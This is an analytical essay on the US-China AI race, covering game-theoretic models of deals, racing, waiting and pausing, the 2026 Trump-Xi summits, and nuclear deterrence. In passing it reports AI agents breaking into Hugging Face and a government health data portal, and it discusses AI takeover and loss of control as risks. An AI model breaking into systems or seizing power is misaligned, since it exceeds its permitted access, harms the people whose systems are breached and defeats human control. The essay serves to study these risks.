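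The real AI race seems closer to the case in which a state that is far behind keeps racing. Companies and armies can use each improvement long before anyone builds transformative AI, and Chinese policymakers care a great deal about these uses. A longer American lead probably wouldn't persuade China to stop, and it would give Washington less reason to offer China anything in return for stopping.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the lagging state was willing to come second at any distance, but the leading state refused to share at any distance because it had too little to lose. So the fear of a rival's decisive advantage can tempt a lagging state to attack, but it can also make the leading state willing to bargain.

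### Why the deal can survive without inspectors

The lagging state could cheat by doing research in secret, and the leading state by hiding its discoveries. Stafford and Trager examined each kind of cheating in a separate version of the model.

Even when the lagging state can cheat on a deal by hiding its research, it can't make wide use of anything the leading state hasn't shared without giving itself away. An accident would also expose it, and much of what it discovered in secret would duplicate what it was going to receive for free. Its one gain is a chance of reaching transformative AI first. If transformative AI is a long way off, or if accidents are likely or would do a lot of damage, cheating isn't worth the money. In other settings it is, and the leading state can see this, so no deal happens.

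When the leading state can hide its discoveries, the lagging state can't insist on one old discovery for each new one. The two states can instead agree to one transfer every few periods and return to racing if a transfer doesn't arrive. This deal can also last, but it sometimes collapses by bad luck, because the leading state has made no recent discoveries and has nothing left to hand over.

Each of these results assumes that only one state can't monitor the other. Stafford and Trager don't show that the bargain holds when neither can, which is closer to how Washington and Beijing would start. They also think that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary in practice. But large-scale research requires hiring people and buying equipment, which is hard to conceal.

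### Why cash can fail where technology works

The leading state can't get its rival to stop racing by making regular payments, because a state that takes the money and does no research falls further behind every year, which weakens its threat to resume the race. Suppose the leading state would stop paying once the gap reached ten discoveries, because by then its rival couldn't usefully race. The lagging state can foresee this, so it would resume racing at nine. The leading state can foresee that too, so it would stop paying at eight. The same reasoning continues back to the start, so neither state signs a deal. A single large payment also fails, because the lagging state can take it and carry on racing.

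Sharing discoveries keeps the gap constant, so the lagging state can always go back to racing, and the leading state always has a reason to keep its side of the deal. This addresses the commitment problem, because the lagging state's bargaining position doesn't weaken while it waits.

Cash works in some settings, occasionally including ones where sharing technology doesn't. It fails most clearly when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. Access to the leader's models over the internet would probably have the same weakness as cash, because the lagging state would learn little about how the models work and the leader could cut it off. Chips are more like shared technology, since they add to the lagging state's own ability to race.

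### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their real-world case. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without the bomb, including several that American intelligence thought could build one within a decade, objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The superpowers revised the draft, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

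The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an imperfect example. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States hadn't committed to helping countries that gave up the bomb, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Some studies also find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. Stafford and Trager note that minor powers under a major power's nuclear protection can take risks that major powers can't. That makes the treaty a better guide to how an American ally might behave than to how China would.

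The bigger problem for China is that it would have to agree to come second to transformative AI, with no promise about what the winner would do afterwards. Stafford and Trager also leave out sabotage, which they suggest as a future extension. A lagging state that can sabotage has a better outside option, so it would demand more.

### Does parity make a deal easier?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued the opposite in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published on the legal site Lawfare. They doubted that China had caught up, but thought that if it had, both countries should race less.

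One analogy compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run if the opponent has to cover the full ten miles. Two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race if they can.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that dominating the world is worth 1 to a state, being dominated is worth 0, and a truce that keeps the current balance is worth 0.7, because most governments would rather avoid ruin than gamble for supremacy. A state should then accept a truce whenever its chance of winning is below 70 percent. At parity, both states accept. If the leading state's chance is 80 percent, it refuses. To get a truce, the lagging state would have to offer the leader something worth at least 0.1, such as minerals or inspections, or make racing less valuable by threatening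 to cause trouble.

The apparent conflict with the Goldilocks effect, in which a lagging state that is too close behind refuses the deal, arises because the two deals have different terms. In Stafford and Trager's bargain the lagging state concedes the race, which is a lot to ask of a state with a 35 percent chance of winning, while in Goldstein and Salib's truce nobody concedes. With the illustrative value of 0.7 and the odds in the table, a truce works at a gap of one, where the leading state has a 65 percent chance of winning, and fails at a gap of two, where it has a 76 percent chance. A lagging state close behind should therefore propose a truce or a joint project, and one somewhat further back should offer to sell its restraint.

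Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US-Chinese laboratory with two chief executives, equal control and an equal split of the tax revenue. Both countries would get the strongest systems at the same time. Each government would suspect the other of racing in secret, so the laboratory would have to stay at the frontier. For the same reason, Goldstein and Salib also suggest transparency measures like those in New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia.

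They respond to the objection that AI has no finish line and that a bigger lead may bring ever larger rewards. In such a race, they argue, effort is worth least when the two sides are level, because the first steps ahead bring little reward and the rival can match them. This holds only if the rival sees those steps and matches them in time. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun using their best models to train the next generation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026), and some researchers think that whoever masters this first could gain a permanent lead. If they are right, a small lead near parity could be very valuable, and a truce would be harder to trust just when both sides most want one.

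### Why a leader that is far ahead refuses

Trump has summed up the leader's case against sharing AI by saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On 29 September 2026, a few days after hosting Xi in Washington, he ruled out a joint AI venture with China because it would mean "giving a lot of secrets" away (MyJoyOnline, *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*). He also rejected working with Xi on governing AI, saying this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

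Refusing to bargain makes sense for a state far enough ahead, as Goldstein and Salib accept. The leading state can try to lengthen its lead instead. After DeepSeek released r1, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for tighter controls on chip sales to China. If those controls work, they reduce what China can get in return for restraint.

A government's choices depend on how large it believes the gap is. Trump, who talks of leading "by a lot", seems to believe it is larger than the experts PolitiFact consulted do. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. In the table's terms, Washington may be acting as if the gap were three or more, and Beijing as if it were one. This is the worst combination for a deal, because the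 leading state sees no need to make concessions while the lagging state sees no reason to stop racing.

### What the 2026 summits agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Nearly all their agreements on AI were commitments to talk.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to launch talks between their governments on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Trump told reporters on the flight home that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", but gave few details (QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026)). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a relationship of "strategic stability", and China used the same phrase. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared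 their accounts and found that the two governments meant different things by it.

The September summit in Washington produced more. Days earlier in New York, Bessent had proposed to his Chinese counterpart that each country notify the other of AI incidents. On the day of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi said in his opening remarks at the White House that AI must stay "always under human control", but he didn't propose a limit on what anyone could build, so his position was closer to Trump's than it sounded.

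The White House then announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, with its next meeting due by November. It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents, though *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain. According to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), China said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

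Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to make an incident channel work, the US and Chinese governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. By 17 November the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

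Before the November summit in Shenzhen, held alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced the main AI result, an agreement between the leaders that a human should be involved before any major military operation is launched. China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. AsiaOne's report on the outcome doesn't mention a separate session of the Dialogue, so it is unclear whether one took place.

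The military agreement is the only AI result of the three summits that limits anything. It applies to how armies use AI and leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. The public knows it mainly through Bessent's description, which doesn't define "major" or mention any way of checking compliance. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with the competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The agreement may still be worth having, but the leading state gives up little by accepting it, since few commanders would want to let a machine decide to start a war.

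Neither China nor the United States has publicly promised to train smaller models, delay a release, accept inspections or share research. China used its minerals and market mostly to bargain over tariffs and export controls. Even there it didn't get what it most wanted on AI, because a new American rule restricting its access to advanced chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Trump hinted at something close to Stafford and Trager's bargain that week. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported his suggestion that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. In Stafford and Trager's model, handing over old technology as new technology arrives keeps the gap constant. But Trump didn't make the offer conditional on Chinese restraint, so it would be a sale rather than a bargain about the race.

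All of this fits the idea that a leader far ahead refuses to bargain over AI itself, but doesn't prove it. Trump also calls fears of AI a "hoax", and a president who believes that would see little reason to limit AI, whatever the size of the lead. Growing parity doesn't explain why the talks progressed either, since some estimates had China's lag increasing in late 2026.

Shared risk better explains the progress. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said that one had breached a government health data portal. These accidents came from the leading state, which would continue its research under Stafford and Trager's deal, so China's staying out of the race would not have prevented them. If such accidents are what worries Beijing, it needs to secure American restraint as well as offer its own, and it probably has less to offer than the US would want in return.

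Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

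## The case for racing on, waiting, or stopping

A lagging state that neither strikes a deal nor attacks must keep racing, wait while it protects itself, or stop.

### Cutting corners to catch up

A lagging state can expect to lose if it works as carefully as the leader, so it has more reason than the leader to skip safety tests or deploy a system it doesn't fully understand.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this temptation. Two states learn about a powerful and dangerous technology, moving up at random intervals from knowledge level one to level three. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version its knowledge allows. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state at level three has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

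The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, or how much a state would mind its rival winning. It lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

In a simplified version, the leading state is certain to win if the lagging state waits, so waiting is worth −e, where e is the lagging state's enmity. If the lagging state deploys what it has, there is an 11 percent chance of disaster, a 39 percent chance that it wins, and a 50 percent chance that the attempt fails and it loses anyway. Deploying is therefore worth −0.11 − 0.5e, which is better than −e whenever e is above 0.22. More generally, the lagging state deploys when its enmity, multiplied by the chance that its attempt ends the race in victory or disaster, exceeds the chance of disaster.

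| Lagging state | Enmity | Chance the attempt ends the race | Enmity × chance | Chance of disaster | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, fairly capable | 0.6 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.11 | Gamble |
| Friendly, fairly capable | 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.11 | Wait |
| Hostile, far behind | 0.6 | 15% | 0.09 | 0.11 | Wait |

In the full model, a lagging state that catches up to level two can deploy an equally powerful version at much less risk than before (1 percent instead of 11 in one example). Closing the gap makes the race safer if the lagging state was already taking the gamble of deploying, and more dangerous if it had been staying out. The leading state may also take more risks, hoping to win before its rival causes a disaster.

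China's short lag and its rivalry with the United States put it uncomfortably close to the first row. But in the model, a state can win with an inferior system, and its odds of doing so don't fall as its rival pulls further ahead. That assumption makes sense for a cyberweapon, which may work even if the other side has a better one, but less so for superintelligence, where rushing out an older system would probably win nothing. A lagging state that cut corners on superintelligence would more likely skip months of testing to catch up.

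Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity (0.3), both states can hold off while one is behind if deploying their most powerful versions carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. Below about 17 percent, both deploy those versions at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. At higher enmity, states are more willing to take large risks anyway, so reducing those risks is more likely to help.

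### What each side knows about the other

A lagging state may not know how far behind it is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether better information makes a race safer. In its model, each state is randomly assigned a research capability, then chooses how much of it to give up for safety. Giving up one unit makes the technology perfectly safe. The winner deploys the technology, and its chance of avoiding a disaster equals the amount of capability it gave up.

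In the extreme case, each state knows the other's capability and the better performer always wins. The leading state then spends as much on safety as it can without losing the race. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing without a disaster 0.2, and a disaster 0.

| Leading state's lead (units) | Leading state's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
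| 0.8 or more | 100% | 0% |

The lagging state loses in every row, but the closer it is, the less careful the winner can afford to be.

States that discover a wide gap in capabilities compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless small leads are highly decisive. In the example they plot, public knowledge is safer as long as a lead of 0.1 units wins the race less than about 65 percent of the time.

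They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. The example shows that a state can race to catch up when it is already ahead, but it doesn't test the model, because the authors chose their cases to illustrate it.

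The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states spend less on safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. The second assumption probably describes AI better, since a laboratory that is behind can still release a dangerous system or lose control of one.

### Why a bigger disaster may not slow the race

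*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when the threat of disaster would lead a lagging state to give up the race. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.

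A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) at a cost of c. If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, the gain is 1.8. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, neither country wants to be the first to accelerate.

But if the rival is already accelerating, both countries will suffer c anyway. A country that joins in still gains 1.8 without adding to c, however large it is. The threat of a big enough disaster can therefore keep a race from starting, but it gives neither country a reason to drop out alone.

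The model treats the two countries as equals. If accelerating instead raised a lagging state's chance of coming first only from 5 to 10 percent, its gain would be 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, so a fairly small risk would keep it from starting a race, though it would still join one. Abraham and colleagues note that the result could change if two accelerating countries create more danger than one. In that case, a lagging state that held back would make everyone safer, including itself.

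Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the last stage of a race. A state can deploy AGI now or let its rival deploy first. Suppose deployment costs 1, has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and brings the winner a prize worth 6. The other state gets none of the prize but suffers just as much if there is a disaster.

| Cost of a disaster to each state | Value of deploying first | Value of letting the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying first |
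|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| 100 | −48 | −50 | 2 |

The cost of a disaster cancels out because it appears in both columns. With a cost of 10, a state deploys for any prize worth more than 2, though it expects a net loss unless the prize is worth more than 12. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Raising the cost of a disaster to 100 moves the upper end of the range to 102 without making either state more cautious.

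This result depends on the state believing that its rival will deploy anyway, because if nobody deploys, waiting is worth 0, which is better than −3. It also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. With a disaster cost of 10, the suicide region disappears once the second state gets about 45 percent of the prize. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize, and also making whoever deploys liable for the harm, although it is hard to see who could collect from a state that had just won a decisive advantage.

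The third assumption is that both states are equally likely to cause a disaster. A lagging state that has cut corners to catch up is probably more likely to cause one than the leading state. Suppose its system has a 40 percent chance of being safe and the leading state's has a 50 percent chance. The lagging state would deploy first only for a prize worth more than 5 if a disaster means a loss of 10, and more than 27.5 if it means a loss of 100. A worse disaster therefore does make a state more reluctant to deploy first if it knows its system is less likely to be safe.

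Tan considers the opposite case, in which a state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. The worse the possible disaster, the more such a state wants to deploy first. A lagging state could think this way too.

### Following cheaply

Racing from behind costs less if the lagging state can copy stronger models by distilling them. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers, without having to see inside the original.

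In September 2026 three US security agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

Copying won't by itself turn a lag into a lead, but it raises the value of coming second. In the RAND example, if copying raises that value, B, from 4 to 8, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 1.8 to 0.6. Abraham and colleagues leave out any advantage to the second country, but acknowledge that one would change the strategies each side chooses. The advantage would matter most to China if it prioritizes wide use of AI.

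### Waiting

RAND researchers have developed the case for waiting furthest, though their advice is for the United States.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that Washington make its AI industry harder to damage and prepare to counter new military uses of AI as rivals develop them. Their priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible. They don't aim to win the race or slow it down.

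Critics of an all-out race object that it relies on too many things going right. An anonymous critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists the assumptions they question: that the United States will get AGI first, that the benefits will come quickly, that rivals won't attack beforehand, that the advantage will last, and that society will cope with the disruption. If each assumption independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The argument is even stronger for a lagging state, which has less reason to expect to be first.

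Mazarr, who proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of sabotage, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and not in every field at once. On this view, even large advances would take years to matter, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. There would then be no single moment when one state could dominate the others, so the others would not be forced to attack or surrender.

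He expects smaller and more numerous dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, or AI systems causing harm on their own. Preparing for them means strengthening cybersecurity, protecting power and water systems, training the public, and practising how to operate when important systems fail.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues on competitive grounds that resilience and risk management should be central to a national AI strategy.

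### Does advice for Washington suit a weaker state?

Resilience probably suits a lagging state better than it suits the leader. Spare generators and well-protected networks don't require the world's best AI, and they limit what a stronger rival can extract by threats. They also give the lagging state less reason to attack early. In the earlier ten-period example, the best deal on offer would be worth more to the lagging state than attacking if resilience kept its later share above about 0.22, rather than letting it fall to 0.05.

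Countering a rival's new weapons is harder. A state whose AI is nine months behind may not be able to find and fix the weaknesses that the leader's systems can exploit. It also needs advance warning of new threats. Frelinger and Mueller propose a national intelligence centre for AI, but the *Analytical Evaluation Report* doubts that intelligence agencies could spot dangerous uses of AI in time if, as RAND maintains, they can't reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI. The report also disputes the description of Rideout as "relatively low-cost", because protecting and dispersing facilities takes money and engineers away from building AI. That tradeoff is worse for a state with fewer chips.

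Mazarr proposes that the United States keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. A lagging state that followed the same advice would keep racing, though less frantically. He also proposes a pledge not to attack a rival's AI. By making it, the lagging state would give up its threat of sabotage, which may be one of its few sources of leverage, in return for a promise that the leading state could break once it was stronger.

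The biggest uncertainty is how fast AI will advance. If AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly, waiting may only delay defeat, as argued in the anonymous critique. A country can recover from a cyberattack, but it has no similar protection against a rival whose science and industry are growing many times faster than its own. Waiting therefore makes most sense to a government that expects AI to change the world gradually, as China's government mostly seems to.

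### Stopping

The forum post *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues that a lagging state should stop building superintelligence without waiting for the leader to stop. A state that is going to lose the race anyway might as well lose in a way that reduces the chance of an AI takeover, in which an uncontrolled system seizes power from people. The argument depends on four conditions.

- The lagging state can't win, whatever it does.
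- The leading state won't slow down enough out of caution for the lagging state to overtake it.
- The lagging state would rather survive under a victorious rival than see AI take over. If it expects the winner to treat it brutally, it may not.
- The first state past some threshold controls the world, and there is no consolation prize worth racing for.

The leading state also has reason to pause if it can see that its rival has stopped, and if its lead is large enough that it could still win if the rival started again. It could use the time to make its systems safer. The lagging state doesn't have to be sure of this, since even a small chance of a pause reduces the risk.

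How much stopping reduces the risk of an AI takeover depends on how likely the leader is to pause in response. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the lagging state, surviving in second place 0.5, and a takeover 0. The risk of takeover is 30 percent unless the leader pauses, which would cut it to 10 percent. If the leader has a 10 percent chance of pausing, stopping lowers the average risk to 28 percent and is worth 0.36. Racing is worth more if the lagging state has even a 3 percent chance of winning when no takeover occurs. If the leader has a 50 percent chance of pausing, stopping is worth 0.40, and racing is better only if that chance of winning is above about 14 percent.

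China doesn't seem to meet these conditions. Its developers are close enough to still be competing, and even if China loses the race, it would benefit a good deal from a second-rate system that makes factories and hospitals work better.

The main objection to a lone pause by the lagging state is that it would change little. The leading state would carry on, and the lagging state would still be exposed to any disaster the leader caused. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one accelerating country is enough to create the full risk, which supports this objection. But in Gan's game, the risk of catastrophe falls from 40 to 20 percent if one of two racing states stops.

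The Emery-Xu model gives another reason to think a lone pause could help. As the gap widens, the leading state can put more effort into safety without losing the race, so the risk could fall even if the leading state never paused. This requires the leading state to notice that the pressure has eased and respond by being more careful. American companies also compete with each other, so they would still have reason to hurry if China halted.

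*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when halting work on superintelligence is in a state's own interest, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far apart the states are, both pause, both race, each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leading state pauses while the lagging state races in the hope of overtaking it. The lagging state does not stop alone in any of these four outcomes. Caution slows a state down, which matters less to one that would probably win anyway.

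The forum post's author has also mostly abandoned the argument. In a note added in May 2026, they wrote that progress might not be smooth enough for the scenario to play out, and that a short pause wouldn't be nearly long enough to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

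## How much a state should fear coming second

Whether a lagging state should attack, bargain, race or wait depends mostly on how bad it would be to come second. A government can estimate its expected loss by multiplying the chance that the leading state gains a decisive advantage, the chance that it would abuse that advantage, and the harm if it did.

The table compares four views. A harm of 100 means the end of the state's independence. Every number is an assumption used only to illustrate the method.

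| View | Chance of a decisive advantage | Chance of abuse | Harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80% | 70% | 100 | 56 |
| Nuclear weapons still protect us | 3% | 70% | 100 | 2 |
| The leader would hold back | 80% | 10% | 100 | 8 |
| Second place is bearable | 80% | 70% | 15 | 8 |

Suppose the lagging state would lose 30 by launching a preventive attack. Only the alarmed government would consider one, and only if it expected the attack to more than halve the danger, because halving it would reduce the government's expected loss by only 28.

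Most positions in the debate depend on one of these columns. The claim that rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance holds only if all three numbers are high. People who trust nuclear deterrence question how likely a decisive advantage is, and people who want the United States to bind itself in advance hope to make abuse less likely. The argument that a lagging state should stop holds only if coming second is less harmful than an AI takeover.

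### How AGI could shift power

In the CNAS report, Jacob Stokes names five ways AGI could shift power: faster economic growth, influence over global information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control, and downstream political effects. The political effects probably include damage to social cohesion, since Stokes recommends programmes to prevent it.

Loss of control and political upheaval could leave the first state to build AGI weaker than it was before. The other three favour the leader only if it can put AGI to use. Stokes points out that AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which it might not always do.

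In Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of a brilliant drone swarm designed by AGI. Someone would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to reorganise itself around the weapon, which would take thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Fearon also doubts that AI could persuade a whole population to share its owner's opinions. He expects that more propaganda would make people more divided and distrustful.

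### Whether a lead could cancel nuclear weapons

North Korea has a minuscule economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon uses this example to argue that an AI lead, or the wealth it brought, would not let one nuclear power conquer another. To change that, AGI would have to give its owner either the ability to disarm an enemy in a first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

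A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. As a rough illustration, suppose the lagging state has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is about 5 percent, and on average three survive. Even at 99.9 percent per warhead, at least one would survive about one time in four.

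The attacker's best hope is a single cause that disables many warheads at once, such as a cyberattack on the command system, which could stop every launch. Fearon argues that states can isolate these systems from outside networks, and that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Delaney considers using tiny drones to block the launch mechanisms, and expects this to leave potentially dozens of warheads working.

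Defence is harder still, according to Fearon, because the lagging state could use decoys and missiles that change course at random, or smuggle bombs into the other country in advance. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. The only threat Fearon has no answer to is an AGI that could brainwash or extort the people who control the weapons.

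Many of these countermeasures take time to build. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could let a nuclear power disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that existing arsenals probably only buy time to build ones that are harder to destroy, and that a state without comparable AI would probably build them too slowly and eventually lose its power. Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken today's nuclear forces and that the rush to restore them could be dangerous.

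The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the lagging state can hide and protect its weapons faster than the leader learns to find them. A steady lag of seven to nine months probably leaves it enough time, but a lag that grew every year might not.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that if nuclear deterrence survives, even a state with far better AI will face significant limits on what it can impose on its nuclear-armed rivals. They said that if AI undermines deterrence, that state could threaten and dominate them. Analysts writing for Perry World House think so-called wonder weapons would bring a significant military advantage, but that a state would still be constrained in turning that advantage into political results.

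### Whether a lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, RAND, 2026) models when an early lead in AGI fades and when it keeps growing. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Imitation and investment tend to close these gaps. But the gaps also widen one another, because wider use generates experience that improves the AI, better AI spreads faster, and the extra income pays for more chips.

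Take the case in which chips are plentiful and AI doesn't improve itself. The lead grows if

(effect of use on quality) × (effect of quality on use) > (rate at which the quality gap closes) × (rate at which the use gap closes)

In one of Sytsma's examples, both effects are 0.9 and both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year on their own. The product of the effects, 0.81, is greater than the product of the rates, 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower imitates quickly. If the effects were 0.05 and 0.1, their product would be 0.005 and the lead would fade. If a better AI also speeds up its own improvement enough to outpace imitation, the lead grows whatever the other effects are.

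Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with settings drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the half of the simulations in which investment responds quickly to new opportunities.

| Leader's head start | Lead fades | Leader becomes at least 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% |

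In the remaining runs the lead grows slowly, and after 20 years the leader is on average about 30 percent richer. Self-improving AI is present in 96 percent of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, which allow for very strong self-improvement, so they aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that AGI works reliably and can fully replace human workers. Its more useful result is that a longer head start barely changes the chance that the lead fades. A state seven to nine months behind should therefore worry less about the exact number of months than about whether AI has started to accelerate its own development.

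So far, China's lag in AI has neither closed nor grown rapidly. This is consistent with diffusion keeping pace with the leader, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if AI did most of the research.

Sytsma also tested interventions that begin once the leader is five times richer. The strongest package, which slows the leader's research and its acquisition of hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25. A lagging state would find this package hard to use, because it resembles the export controls that the United States applies to China. China's nearest equivalent is its control of rare earths. A government that expects self-improving AI but has few peaceful ways to slow the leader might see these results as an argument for early sabotage.

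A permanent economic lead is still not a decisive strategic advantage. Sytsma does not claim that the leader could compel others by force, and if Fearon is right, a state could be a hundred times poorer than its rival and remain safe from invasion. Over time, though, the poorer state would have less to spend on keeping its nuclear weapons safe.

### Whether the leader can prove it would hold back

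Even a leader with a decisive advantage might leave its rivals alone, but the commitment problem makes it hard to convince them of this in time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a four-step game to examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival.

1. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but the lagging state has only an estimate. A restrained leader gains nothing from trampling its rival.
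2. The leader sends a signal, such as a public promise or a deposit of money, that costs it something now or later.
3. The lagging state sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack hurts both sides and ends the game.
4. If there is no attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to trample the lagging state.

Patell and Guest use symbols for the payoffs, but suppose, for example, that an attack lowers each side's payoff by 30, and that trampling lowers the lagging state's payoff by 100 and raises an aggressive leader's by 50. If neither side tramples or attacks, both get 0. Without any signal, the lagging state attacks if it thinks the chance that the leader is aggressive is above 30 percent.

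A leader can't show that it is restrained simply by spending money. A restrained leader would pay up to 30 to avoid an attack. An aggressive leader would pay up to 80, because it would also gain 50 from dominating its rival later. An aggressive leader will therefore pay any price that a restrained one would, so the rival can't tell from the payment which kind it faces. The same is true of future costs that the leader will bear however it behaves.

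If the leader would lose at least 50 by breaking its promise not to trample the lagging state, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping it. The lagging state then doesn't need to know which type of leader it faces. The penalty could be a damaged reputation or the loss of a deposit.

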